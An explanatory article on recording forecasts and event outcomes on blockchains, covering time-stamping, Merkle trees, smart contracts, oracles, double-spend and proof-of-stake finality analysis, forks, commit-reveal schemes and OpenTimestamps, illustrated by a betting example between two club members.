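# Using blockchains to record event outcomes and reward forecasts

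## Forecasts, outcomes and ledgers: the basics

A forecast is a statement, made before an event, of how likely the event is. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets pay people according to how their forecasts turn out, so they need a trustworthy record of what people predicted and what happened. A ledger is a list of entries that people can add to but cannot alter without leaving evidence. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without their operators having to trust one another. Since 2011, developers have proposed using blockchains to record the outcomes of events and make payments based on them.

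Suppose two club members, Ruth and Omar, forecast whether a candidate named Hale will win an election. Ruth puts the chance at 70% and Omar at 40%. Each gives $50 to the organiser, Dana, who types both numbers into a spreadsheet. Whoever gave the higher probability to the eventual result will take the $100. Hale loses, so the money should go to Omar, but Ruth now insists that she said 30%, which would make her the winner. Nobody can prove otherwise, because the spreadsheet shows only what somebody last typed into it. Dana could also change the recorded election result or keep the money.

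Omar can count on his $100 only if four conditions hold. The recorded forecast must be the one Ruth gave at the time. The question must be the one they both answered. If Hale led on election night but lost the recount, "Hale wins" could refer to either count, and whoever chooses the meaning afterwards decides whose forecast wins. The recorded outcome must match what happened. And the payment must follow from the forecast, the question and the outcome, regardless of what Dana prefers. Cryptography handles the forecast well, and programs on a blockchain can handle the payment. A ledger will preserve the question's wording but cannot fix unclear wording. Most of the difficulty is in making sure the recorded outcome is correct.

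### Recording the forecast

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, ask two things of such a function h. It must be easy to compute, and nobody should be able to find, with any feasible amount of computing, two different texts x and x′ for which h(x) = h(x′). SHA-256, the function Bitcoin uses, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If Ruth hashes the sentence "Hale wins: 70%" and gives Omar the code before the election, she cannot later produce a sentence with "30%" in it that yields the same code. (Omar could uncover the number early by hashing every percentage from 0 to 100 and comparing, so a forecaster who wants secrecy adds a random string, which turns the code into a proper commitment.)

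Ruth needs a digital signature to show that she wrote the sentence, because a hash does not identify the author. Her software generates two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she shares. She uses the private key to compute a tag for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the tag fits the message and came from the holder of the private key. Omar can now show that Ruth signed "70%", and Dana cannot invent a forecast in Ruth's name. But a signature does not reliably show when it was made, so Ruth could still sign a second sheet on the morning after the election, with 30% and a false date on it.

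Dana could establish the time by printing Ruth's hash in a newspaper before the vote. A contest with a thousand entrants would need a thousand printed lines, but a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces this to one. Software hashes every forecast, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, compare the procedure to a tournament in which only the winner needs publicity and each player remembers a short list of opponents. Ruth keeps her forecast and the hash that hers was paired with in each round, noting which side each was on. With N forecasts, she keeps about log₂ N hashes, or ten for 1,024 entrants. Anyone can use her records to recompute the root and compare it with the printed one.

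A block is a batch of entries together with the Merkle root of the batch and the hash of the previous block, which links the blocks into a chain. Suppose block 500 contains Ruth's 70% forecast and Dana changes it to 30%. This changes the block's root and therefore its hash, which no longer matches the one stored in block 501. Correcting block 501 breaks the link to block 502, and so on up to the newest block. If Dana had the only copy, she could recompute the whole chain in an afternoon, since hashing takes little computation. Other people's copies are an obstacle, as are rules that make blocks hard to replace, though how hard varies a great deal between blockchains.

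Omar doesn't need to store all of it to check. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper behind the oldest blockchain still in wide use, gives the size of the summary at the head of each block as about 80 bytes. With a block every ten minutes, the summaries add up to 4.2 megabytes a year. Someone who keeps only these summaries can confirm that an entry belongs to a block by recomputing the path from the entry to the block's Merkle root.

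### Making the payment

Blockchains can also keep track of money, using tokens, which are units of ownership recorded as entries on a ledger. Nakamoto defined an electronic coin as a chain of digital signatures. To pass the coin on, its owner signs a hash of the previous transfer together with the next owner's public key. Signatures alone don't stop an owner from signing the same coin over to two people, so the shared ledger establishes which transfer came first, and only that one counts. The price of many tokens swings widely, so people betting on a blockchain mostly use tokens whose issuers promise to keep each one worth a dollar.

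A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds tokens and pays them out by fixed rules. Ruth and Omar each send it 50 dollar tokens, so Dana no longer holds the money. Its main rule fits on one line: if Hale wins, send 100 to Ruth, otherwise send 100 to Omar. The word "smart" overstates what the program does. Caldarelli, who interviewed early developers, reports in *Before Ethereum. The Origin and Evolution of Blockchain Oracles* (2023) that Nakamoto wrote only of "contracts". Others added "smart" later, partly because the contracts resembled an idea of Nick Szabo's and partly to avoid the legal overtones of "contract".

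The line in Ruth and Omar's contract begins "if Hale wins", but the ledger contains nothing about Hale until somebody enters it. An oracle is any arrangement that brings outside facts onto a blockchain. It may be a person with a signing key, or software that copies figures from an official results page. In the club, the obvious candidate is Dana. She is no longer the bookkeeper or treasurer, but as the oracle she would again decide who receives the money.

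Paul Sztorc, who designed one of the first blockchain prediction markets, illustrates this difficulty with a bet on Brexit. In *The Oracle Problem* (Sztorc, 2017), Arthur and Beatrix each put £500 into a box, and they need a guarantee at that moment that the box will pay the right person after the vote. Ordinary software would look up the result online. A blockchain is "ignorant of 'real world' data" and cannot rely on a lookup, because every computer on the network must be able to re-check the entire history at any later date and agree on every byte, and nobody can go back and check what Google showed yesterday. Someone, say Charles, therefore has to report the result, and the network can confirm that he signed the report but not that it is true. If Arthur has lost, he can offer Charles anything up to the £1,000 in the box to report the opposite. An honest reporter therefore gives up a possible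 theft at least as large as the sum that depends on the report, and Sztorc defines the oracle problem as how to manage that cost.

Ruth and Omar's bet is between two particular people. A prediction market replaces it with a share that anyone can buy or sell, which pays $1 if the event happens and $0 if it does not. Ruth, who thinks Hale has a 70% chance of winning, is glad to pay $0.60 for a share that pays if Hale wins. Omar, who puts the chance at 40%, is glad to pay $0.40 for a share that pays if Hale loses. If each buys a hundred, the market takes in $60 + $40 = $100, exactly what it will owe whichever way the vote goes. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets, stress this full backing as a difference from bookmakers, who back the odds they quote with a promise to pay. When Hale loses, Omar collects $100, a profit of $60.

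Because all shares of one kind are identical, Ruth could also have sold hers before election day if the polls had turned. Such trading moves the price, which people read as a rough probability. The market's ledger records purchases but not the beliefs behind them, so it shows that Ruth paid $0.60 but not her 70% estimate.

### From time-stamps to Polymarket

The chain of hashes is older than any digital currency. Haber and Stornetta, then at the research company Bellcore, wanted an equivalent for digital files of the laboratory notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make tampering visible. In their scheme, a time-stamping service issues signed certificates, each containing the details of the previous request and a hash that depends on all the earlier certificates. The service cannot give a document a future date, because it would need requests that have not yet arrived, and it cannot backdate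 one because customers already hold the certificates from that time. They conceded that the service could still commit one kind of fraud, by fabricating an entire false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious checker.

Wide publication makes that fraud much harder. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement, which would end up on library microfilm in many places. The company Surety has run a service based on these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with the then-current hash in the *New York Times*.

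Nakamoto kept the chain and replaced the company and the newspaper with a network of computers that anyone could join. Haber and Stornetta wrote or co-wrote three of the eight works cited in Nakamoto's paper. Caldarelli recounts that Nakamoto told Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, that data from outside the chain could split it if the data differed from one computer to the next. Hearn still added the word "oracle" to Bitcoin's wiki on 25 July 2011, to describe a server that signs a transaction once a stated condition comes true. His example was a will that releases money to a grandson after the grandfather's death.

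Intrade, an online prediction market with a single operator, shut down over the winter of 2012–13. Sztorc wanted a market that no authority could close in the same way, and published the first version of his design, Truthcoin, in early 2014. A later version, *Truthcoin* (Sztorc, 2015), seems to echo the Bitcoin paper deliberately. Nakamoto had written that digital signatures lose their main benefits if a trusted third party must still prevent double spending, and Sztorc made the same argument about smart contracts if a trusted third party must supply their information. He proposed replacing that party with a large body of token holders who would vote on outcomes.

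Simpler oracles reached users sooner. Caldarelli describes Reality Keys, which the developer Edmund Edgar released in early 2014. For each yes-or-no question it published two public keys, and after the event it released the private key for the correct answer, which let the winner unlock the stake. At first Edgar's own team looked up the answers, so users had to trust them much as Ruth and Omar trust Dana. Orisi, a project of the same year, divided that trust among several oracles. In its example of an election bet, the two parties choose seven oracles, so that a briber would have to bribe most of them. But Orisi's transactions were long and unusual, and most of the operators who assemble Bitcoin's blocks would not include them. The team found one willing group, with about 7% of the network's computing power. It later gave up the project, and Truthcoin never launched either.

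Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in 2015, removed much of this friction by letting anyone write and store a smart contract. Augur, whose design dates from the same year, closely followed Truthcoin, including its vote on outcomes. In 2014, a group at Princeton had instead proposed that named arbiters decide outcomes. Polymarket, which Rahman and colleagues date to 2020, combines the two approaches. Its traders use an order book, as in the Princeton design, while an outside oracle called UMA settles outcomes. UMA's token holders vote only when somebody disputes a reported result.

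The 2024 American presidential race brought Polymarket into the mainstream news. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, put trading on the 2024 elections at $8.5 billion across Polymarket and Kalshi, a rival that runs as a conventional centralised exchange. The 2026 midterms drew $2.7 billion, less than the $3.1 billion already traded on the 2028 elections. Elections have become a small part of Polymarket's trading. The data vendor TickFoundry, in *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026), added up every trade that Polymarket's contracts recorded on Polygon, the blockchain they run on. In the thirty days to 2 November 2026, trading averaged $86.6 million a day, of which sports and esports made up 71% and the midterms 3.4%. In the last month before the 2024 vote, election markets had made up 77% of trading.

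Those contracts no longer handle all trading under the Polymarket name. The company has a separate American platform, Polymarket US, which Pew Research Center leaves out of its Polymarket totals. *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (EconoTimes, 2026) put its October trading at about $14.77 billion, more than five times the Polygon figure for roughly the same month. The two counts may value a trade differently, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the company's trading now happens outside the contracts TickFoundry measured.

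## Deciding whether a blockchain is the right record

A forecast market can work without a blockchain, as Kalshi does. A blockchain might add a record that outsiders can trust without having to trust the company that runs the market, and some people want to keep far more than forecasts in such records.

### The ledger of record

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wants blockchains to become the standard source on past events. He calls this the "ledger of record" in *Microhistory and Macrohistory*, a chapter of his online book *The Network State*. He argues that most of today's digital record sits on the servers of a few companies that can delete it under pressure, and that most posts have no signature or reliable date. An entry on Bitcoin's blockchain is harder to falsify because a forger would have to defeat its signature,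 hash or time-stamp without disturbing the later entries that depend on it.

Srinivasan gives the example of a photograph of Stalin with companions who were later airbrushed out of the official version. If somebody had recorded a hash of the original, a historian still couldn't be sure the photograph was genuine, but would know it existed years before the official one, and few people would fake something so specific so early. Srinivasan accepts that the entry proves only who recorded what, and when.

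Srinivasan has also applied the idea to forecasts. In *Balaji Srinivasan on the Power and Promise of the Blockchain* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he complained that opinion columnists keep no record of which predictions came true. He said venture capitalists have such a record in their returns. He thought blockchains had made starting prediction markets cheap enough that other people who give opinions for a living might get one too.

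The complaint about columnists is fair, but a blockchain would not resolve it, because a sentence like "there is a real danger of recession" can never turn out wrong. Libraries already hold dated copies of the columns, which the columnists cannot change. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts without a blockchain, by asking them for probabilities of precisely defined events. A tamper-evident ledger would have helped only if the experts had suspected Tetlock of altering their answers.

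In *What Blockchain Oracles Do Not See* (2021), Mike Elias, the founder of the crypto company Ideamarket, argued that people can agree on every piece of data and still disagree about what happened. Everybody could agree on the text of Donald Trump's November 2020 tweet claiming he had won the election, but many people did not believe the Associated Press's call for Joe Biden. Elias also doubted that the public could ever tell a sound oracle from a corrupted one. He expected powerful people to praise the ledger while corrupting its oracles and picking out the entries that suited them.

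Putting a falsehood on a blockchain is easy. Bits on Blocks' *Just because it's on a blockchain it doesn't mean it's true* (2016) describes how its writer deliberately attached a false text to a Bitcoin payment. The text contained the sum 1+1=3 and described an event that never took place. The operator who assembled block 412,248 checked the signature, the length of the text and whether the payment created coins from nothing. About 5,500 other computers then accepted the block without checking the arithmetic. Even Michael Casey, who calls blockchains perhaps the only unbreakable record of history, concedes in CoinDesk's *History That We Can Trust* (2022) that people can store a lie in one permanently.

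Elias's election example is a stronger objection to the idea of a shared history than to a bet. Ruth and Omar need to agree beforehand on whose announcement will decide the bet, but not on whether Hale's election was fair or what it shows about the country. If a bet on the 2020 election had named the Associated Press, someone who believed the election was stolen could still have accepted that they had lost the bet.

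His worry about oracles is harder to answer. Chainlink Today's *Our information supply chain is broken* reports a keynote speech in which Srinivasan proposed that oracles record the facts and separate "advocates" write narratives that readers can check against them. His test case was price data, since he thought people who could solve the oracle problem for prices could probably solve it for much else. But prices are unusually easy, because many exchanges quote the price of bitcoin every second, and an oracle can take the middle value and ignore one false quote. An election happens only once, and Srinivasan himself, in The Network State's *Political Power and Technological Truth*, includes who is president and where a border lies among the truths that depend on what people believe. Many forecasting questions are of this kind, and for them the ledger can at best record what a named authority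 declared.

### Rewriting old entries under proof of work

The narrower claim, that nobody can quietly change an old entry, can be tested by calculation. Computing one hash is quick, so Bitcoin makes each block take many attempts to produce. Operators called miners search for a number that, when included in the block's summary, gives a hash beginning with a required number of zero bits. They can find it only by trial and error, and each additional zero bit doubles the expected number of tries, but anyone can check the answer with a single hash. This is called proof of work, and the computers on the network follow the chain that contains the most of it.

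To change block 500, Dana would have to redo the work for that block and every later one while the other miners kept adding to the chain. Nakamoto analysed this as a race. If the attacker has a share q of the computing power and everyone else has the remaining p = 1 − q, the attacker finds the next block with probability q and somebody else finds it with probability p.

Suppose the attacker is one block behind, and call the chance of ever drawing level a. With probability q, the attacker finds the next block and is level at once. With probability p, the gap grows to two blocks, and closing it means making up one block twice, which has probability a². So

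a = q + p·a²

This equation has two solutions, a = 1 and a = q/p. An attacker with less than half the power tends to fall further and further behind, so the second solution applies. Making up z blocks means making up one block z times, and the chance of ever doing so is

(q/p)^z

An attacker with 10% of the computing power who is six blocks behind catches up with probability (0.1/0.9)⁶ = 1/531,441, or about 0.0000019. If the attacker has at least half the power, the probability is 1, however far behind the attacker starts.

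The formula gives the chance of catching up for an attacker who is a full six blocks behind. An attacker who plans to take back a payment would start earlier, building a secret alternative chain from the moment of paying, while the recipient waits for six blocks to appear. Nakamoto's fuller calculation allows for this head start. While the honest miners find z blocks, the attacker finds zq/p on average, which here is two-thirds of a block. The actual number varies, so Nakamoto used the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events, to calculate the probability of each number k. Multiplying each probability by the chance of making up the remaining 6 − k blocks, and adding the results, gives 0.0002428, or about one in 4,100, which is some 130 times the simple figure. More than half of this probability comes from cases where the attacker finds five or more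 blocks during the wait, which happens about once in 1,600 attempts.

Later authors found two flaws in this calculation. It counts the attack as successful once the attacker's chain draws level, but the chain must get one block ahead, as Ozisik and Levine (2017) point out in *An Explanation of Nakamoto's Analysis of Double-spend Attacks*. The second flaw makes the danger look smaller than it is. Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks, but when they are slow the attacker has longer to work. *Double Spend Races* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2017) allows for this, which raises the figure to 0.0005914, or about one in 1,700. The paper also recalculates how long a recipient should wait to keep the risk below 0.1%. The wait rises from five blocks to six against an attacker with 10% of the power, and from 340 to 539 against one with 45%. The remaining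 miners would take about a week to find 539 blocks.

For old records these corrections hardly matter. A year-old forecast has about 52,000 blocks on top of it, far too many for an attacker with a minority of the computing power to replace. An attacker with a majority could replace them, and Ozisik and Levine note that nobody can be sure how much power an attacker has or might bring in. Even a majority attacker can't forge other people's payments, because other computers reject payments without valid signatures. If Ruth controlled most of Bitcoin's computing power, she could replace her own 70% forecast with a backdated forecast of 30%. Omar, with the same power, could remove her forecast but could not write a new one in her name.

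### Finality under proof of stake

Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022. Under proof of stake, operators called validators each deposit at least 32 ETH, the network's currency, which they can lose by cheating. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, describes how their votes make a block final. Time is divided into 12-second slots, each with room for one block, and the first block in every group of 32 slots is a checkpoint. Validators vote for pairs of checkpoints, one earlier and one later, and each vote is weighted by the validator's deposit. When validators holding two-thirds of all deposits vote for a pair, the later checkpoint becomes "justified". It becomes "finalized" once the next checkpoint is justified on top of it. This takes about 13 minutes, according to Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain servers.

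Finality is the point after which people treat an entry as impossible to reverse, although reversal is still possible and ruinously expensive. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017), the paper that introduced this voting scheme, proves that two conflicting checkpoints cannot both become final unless validators with at least a third of the deposits break the rules. If the two checkpoints are at the same height in the chain, each needed votes from validators with two-thirds of the deposits. Two-thirds plus two-thirds exceeds the whole by one-third, so validators with at least a third must have voted for both. Their contradictory signed votes prove that they cheated, and the protocol destroys their deposits. A second rule, which forbids a validator's vote from spanning another of its own, extends the argument to checkpoints at different heights. Chainstack puts total deposits at close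 to 40 million ETH, so an attacker would lose over 13 million ETH, worth tens of billions of dollars.

Proof of work has no equivalent penalty. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) distinguishes attacks that are expensive only because they make the currency's price collapse from attacks that are expensive even if the price holds. Attacks on proof of work belong to the first group, since the attacker still has the mining machines afterwards. If a protocol can identify cheats and confiscate only their deposits, attacks on it belong to the second group.

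Destroying the deposits does not repair the ledger, though. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, another page of the documentation, explains that an attacker with 34% of the deposits could in theory get two versions of the chain finalized at once, if the attacker could also partly control when messages reached other validators. People would then have to agree outside the system on which version to follow. With 66%, the attacker could finalize any version without help.

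Validators who have withdrawn their deposits no longer have money at stake, so they could sign a false history to deceive someone who joins the network later. The documentation's page on *Weak subjectivity* therefore tells newcomers to start with a recent checkpoint from a source they trust, and to compare it with several others.

Finality can also arrive late. In May 2023, Ethereum twice temporarily stopped finalizing blocks because two of the programs that validators run used too much computing power on mostly worthless votes. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* reports that participation fell to 30.7% at its lowest, though most users noticed nothing. A forecasting contract with a strict deadline needs to allow for such delays. Ethereum's figures also don't apply to other chains. Polygon, where Polymarket's public contracts run, has its own validators and much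 smaller deposits.

### Forks, rented computing power and owners' keys

The best-known override of a blockchain's record was made through a software change and required no attack. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016, somebody used a flaw in its code to drain about 3.6 million ETH. Some users wanted to take the money back by changing Ethereum's software. Wilcke (2016), writing for the Ethereum Foundation in *To fork or not to fork*, said that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make that decision. The change went ahead on 20 July, at block 1,920,000, when the new software moved about 12 million ETH into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The money came partly from the thief's contract and partly from one where friendly hackers had secured the rest. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about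 85% of miners followed the change. The others kept the old version running as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the drained ETH.

Elias offers this episode as proof of his argument because, although all the data were public, technically skilled people still disagreed five years later about whether the developers had rolled back the chain, edited balances or done something else. Published accounts do conflict. Fortune (2016) called the fork a "full rollback" that essentially rewrote the ledger. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), Ethereum's technical document on the fork, calls it an "irregular state change" that moved balances without changing the protocol.

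Elias's example is weaker than he thought. The data show the June theft still in its original blocks on both chains, with balances changing only in July, so "rollback" is the wrong word. The data cannot show whether the intervention was right or which chain deserved to be called Ethereum. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) explains that the Foundation chose to support the forked chain after looking at an online vote and at which version application developers were adopting. Anyone with an unsettled bet in a contract that July then had one on each chain, in two currencies with different prices, and needed a reported outcome on both.

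Such rescues have been rare. In 2018, opponents blocked a proposal to release more than 500,000 ETH that a flaw in a popular wallet program had locked. But the DAO fork showed that a contract's rules hold only while the people running the network accept them.

Ethereum Classic then suffered the majority attack that Nakamoto's formula allows. It kept proof of work but attracted only a small fraction of Ethereum's computing power. Similar machines could mine either chain, so an attacker could rent enough of them to outpace Ethereum Classic's miners. Between 31 July and 29 August 2020, attackers replaced long stretches of the chain three times, removing roughly 3,700, 4,200 and 7,000 blocks, the last of which covered more than a day of history. Bitquery, a firm that analyses blockchain data, estimated that the first attacker spent about $200,000 on rented power and double-spent coins worth about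 $5.6 million. Waiting for six blocks, or even six hundred, would not have helped. An attacker who rented power would also have lost little if the currency's price had collapsed, because they owned no mining machines.

A contract may also change while its blockchain works correctly. Developers often split an application into one contract that holds the money and another that contains the rules. The first stores the address of the second, and whoever has the owner's key can change the rules by replacing that address. This lets developers repair mistakes like The DAO's, but it also lets them move users' money. In February 2023, the company behind the lending application Oasis used its upgrade powers to take back tokens worth about $225 million that a thief had stolen from Wormhole, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The company acted on an order from the High Court of England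 and Wales.

The token may also have an owner with similar powers. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, can freeze it at any address, and did so in August 2022 at addresses the US Treasury had sanctioned. Two people who put their stakes into a contract should find out who can upgrade or pause it, and whether they would have time to withdraw before a change took effect.

### Comparing four kinds of record

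Abadi and Brunnermeier argue in *Blockchain Economics* that no ledger can be correct, decentralised and cheap at once. Four kinds of record involve different trade-offs.

| Record | Cost | Whom users must trust | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's database | Ordinary hosting | The operator | What the operator's current copy contains |
| Public transparency log | Hosting, plus outsiders who check the log | The operator and the outside checkers together | That an entry is in the log and earlier entries are unchanged |
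| Hash anchored in Bitcoin | One transaction fee, which many forecasts can share | A majority of Bitcoin's computing power | That a text existed by roughly the time of the block |
| Smart contract holding the money | A fee for each deposit and payout, plus writing and checking the code | The validators, the holders of any owner's keys, and the oracle | What the rules were, who paid in and who received the money |

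A database is often good enough. Abadi and Brunnermeier point out that a central record-keeper has a reason to report honestly, because it would lose its profits if users left. This gives users some protection on a large exchange, where one false result could cost the operator years of fees. The protection is weaker in Dana's club, where the pot is $100 and she earns nothing from keeping the record. Ruth and Omar could improve Dana's spreadsheet at no cost by signing their forecasts and giving each other copies.

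A transparency log keeps a single operator but lets outsiders detect cheating. The main example, Certificate Transparency, grew out of a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, the signed files that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The intruders issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates, and Chrome now rejects new public certificates without receipts from such logs. Each log is a Merkle tree whose root the operator regularly signs. The operator can use a few dozen hashes to prove that the tree contains a given certificate, or that today's tree only adds to yesterday's. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

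These checks catch accidents as well as fraud. In 2021, a single flipped bit in Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, left its entries inconsistent with the root that DigiCert had signed. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, noticed the error, and DigiCert had to stop adding certificates to the log. A forecasting tournament could use the same design to show that nobody had deleted an embarrassing prediction. Hashes that forecasters anchor for themselves cannot show this, because a forecaster may never mention the predictions that turned out badly.

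An anchored hash is the cheapest way to prove a date without trusting an organiser. The organiser combines the forecasts into a Merkle tree and attaches its root to one Bitcoin payment, or uses a free service such as OpenTimestamps that does this for many people at once. Ten thousand forecasts sharing a $5 fee would cost a twentieth of a cent each. Each forecaster has to keep the original text. The times that miners write on blocks can be wrong by an hour or two, so a forecast made minutes before the event needs another kind of evidence. The Network State describes a Chinese patent suit in which a company used a blockchain time-stamp to show that it had filed first.

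Only the smart contract can also make the payment, but its users must accept the risk of faulty code, the powers of any key holders and the need for an oracle. These are worth accepting when strangers want automatic payment and have no organiser they would all trust with the money. An anchored hash is enough if people only need to prove later that a forecast existed before the event, even when there is a cash prize, provided they trust the sponsor to pay it. A log makes sense when they also need to know that the list of forecasts is complete. Ruth and Omar, who see each other every week, could anchor a hash and settle by bank transfer. Two strangers in different countries would want the contract, and would have to agree on who reports whether Hale won.

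## Recording forecasts before the outcome is known

Ruth and Omar have good reason to hide their forecasts from each other until both are in, because whoever gave the result the higher probability takes the $100. Suppose Omar had put Hale's chance at 60% but saw Ruth's 70% before writing his down. An honest 60% would win him the money only if Hale lost. If he wrote 71%, he would win whenever Hale won, which he thinks more likely. Putting the forecasts straight onto a blockchain would not hide them, because anyone can read what a contract stores. Oettler's *Commit Reveal*, a university teaching page, gives the example of a guessing game in which one player stores a secret number in a contract and the other looks it up.

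Scientists had a similar problem long before computers. Robert Hooke discovered his law of springs in 1660 and wanted credit for it without revealing it, so he published the anagram ceiiinosssttuv and only later the Latin sentence it spells, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). An anagram is less binding than a hash, because a clever author can often rearrange the same letters into a different sentence.

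### Commit and reveal

The modern procedure has five steps.

1. Ruth writes her forecast in a format that the club has fixed in advance, here a question number, her name and a three-digit percentage: "Q1;RUTH;070;".
2. Her software adds a salt, which is a random string that nobody else could guess. In this club it is always 128 random bits, written as 32 characters.
3. She computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole line and publishes the hash before the deadline. This is her commitment.
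4. After the deadline, she reveals the line itself, including the salt.
5. Omar hashes the line and checks that he gets the code she published.

The salt stops Omar from finding Ruth's forecast by hashing all 101 whole percentages and seeing which one matches. Without it, a stronger hash function would not stop him, because he would still have only 101 forecasts to try. With the salt, he would have to try each percentage with 2¹²⁸ possible salts. At a billion billion guesses a second, this would take about eleven trillion years for a single percentage. Ruth must keep her salt safe, because she cannot open the commitment without it.

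Without a fixed format, Ruth could choose after the election whether she had said 7% or 70%. If the percentage could have any number of digits, the salt could have any length and nothing separated the two, "7" followed by a salt beginning "0f3a" would be the same line as "70" followed by a salt beginning "f3a". The line also needs her name, because otherwise Omar could copy her code, submit it as his own and repeat her reveal word for word. George's *Sealed Predictions* describes a working website for hidden forecasts that uses a similar format. The site joins the word "sealed", a random number and the text of the claim with colons, then hashes the result with SHA-256.

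*Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2007) showed that a forecaster can use a weak hash function to commit to several predictions at once and later reveal only the correct one. A year before the vote, the three cryptographers announced that they had predicted the winner with a Sony PlayStation 3, and they published a hash of the prediction. They had in fact prepared twelve PDF files that had the same hash but named different winners, including Barack Obama and John McCain. The hash function was MD5, which Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues had broken in 2004.

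Their method could take any two documents and calculate random-looking data to insert into each so that both had the same hash. They hid the data in an invisible image. They gave eight documents the same hash with seven of these calculations, pairing them as in a knockout tournament. When Al Gore won the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, they added four more candidates. Each calculation took under two days on one PlayStation and one ordinary PC. A reader who examined one file, even bit by bit, would have found only one name and no sign of the other eleven.

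A short fixed line like Ruth's leaves little room for hidden data, but the proper remedy is a sound hash function. Nobody has published two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

### OpenTimestamps and its proof files

Ruth also needs evidence of when she made her commitment. She can get it from OpenTimestamps, which the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd launched in 2016.

Ruth saves her line in a file and gives it to the program. The program hashes the file, adds some random data, hashes again and sends the result to a server, so the server never receives the hash of her file. The server combines everything it receives within the same second into a Merkle tree and sends the root to a "calendar", a second server that keeps a public list of such roots. From time to time the calendar combines the waiting roots into a larger tree and puts that tree's root into a Bitcoin transaction.

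Within about a second, Ruth has a small proof file whose name ends in ".ots". It contains the hash of her original file, a list of operations and, at first, the web address of the calendar. A few hours later, when the transaction is in a block, she runs an "upgrade" command, which replaces the address with the remaining operations and the block number. There are only a few kinds of operation, mainly adding certain bytes to the front or end of the data and hashing it. Omar's software hashes Ruth's file, carries out the operations in order and compares the result with the Merkle root in that block's summary.

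Todd's sample proof links a file containing the words "Hello World!" to block 358,391, from 28 May 2015. Its last operations combine the Bitcoin transaction with eleven other hashes to reach the root, which is enough for a block of up to 2,048 transactions. Anyone with a copy of Bitcoin's blockchain can repeat the check without relying on Todd or the calendar.

The calendars cannot produce a false date, because the evidence is in Bitcoin's block. But they can go offline, and a proof that still ends in a calendar's address is useless if that calendar has lost its data. The program reduces this risk by using more than one calendar. OpenTimestamps' home page, *A timestamping proof standard*, lists four default calendars that rely on donations. Ruth should still upgrade her proof soon and keep it with the original file.

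Bitcoin's block times are imprecise, and Todd is almost certain of them only to within a day. The timestamp also has to wait for a transaction, so a forecast that she stamps on the afternoon of the election might end up in a block dated after the first results. A deadline at least a day before the vote avoids this dispute. The proof file also contains the plain hash of her original file. If she left out the salt and sent Omar the proof to show that she had stamped something, he could test each of the 101 possible percentages against that hash. The random data that the program adds would not protect her, because the program adds it after computing the hash.

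### The Metaculus and Tezos project

A forecasting site can use the same construction for its whole archive. Metaculus, a website where many people forecast the same public questions, built an application with support from the foundation behind Tezos, a proof-of-stake blockchain. Every day, the application took a snapshot of the Community Prediction, which combines users' forecasts on each question, and the Metaculus Prediction, the site's own estimate from those forecasts. It hashed the snapshot into a Merkle tree and published the root on Tezos.

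Metaculus wanted to stop people from making false claims about past predictions. If the site had given an event 40% in March, a critic could not later claim that it had given 5%, and Metaculus could not quietly improve the figure to 80%. A Twitter account also posted each day's root to show that there was only one, since Metaculus could otherwise have recorded several versions of a day's forecasts and cited the best one afterwards. According to the announcement, nobody can edit a tweet. People can delete tweets, though, so this safeguard depends on somebody outside Metaculus keeping copies.

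The snapshot covered every question, so it recorded bad forecasts as well as good ones, which most voluntary schemes don't do. But it recorded group forecasts, so it could not show what any one user had predicted. A root contains no forecasts, so anyone checking an old figure also needs the snapshot data.

It is unclear whether the application still runs. The announcement has no date, but the site's page numbering suggests it was published in late 2021 or the first half of 2022. It described the application as a first basic step and included a promise to explore extensions. There is no clear public sign of any extensions, and no notice that Metaculus stopped the daily records.

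### Sealing every possible answer

A time-stamp proves that a text existed by a certain date. It does not identify the author, since Omar could stamp a forecast he had copied from someone's newsletter. A signature would show only that he had put his name to it. A time-stamp also does not show that anyone believed the text. Ruth could seal a forecast of 70% while privately believing the probability is 40%, unless the payment rule gives her a reason to report her real estimate.

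The most damaging gap is that a time-stamp does not show how many other texts the same person stamped. Todd gives the example of a colleague who said one thing in an online chat and now claims to have said another. If the person who kept the chat log could have foreseen the dispute, a time-stamp on the log would not settle it, because that person could have stamped two conflicting logs.

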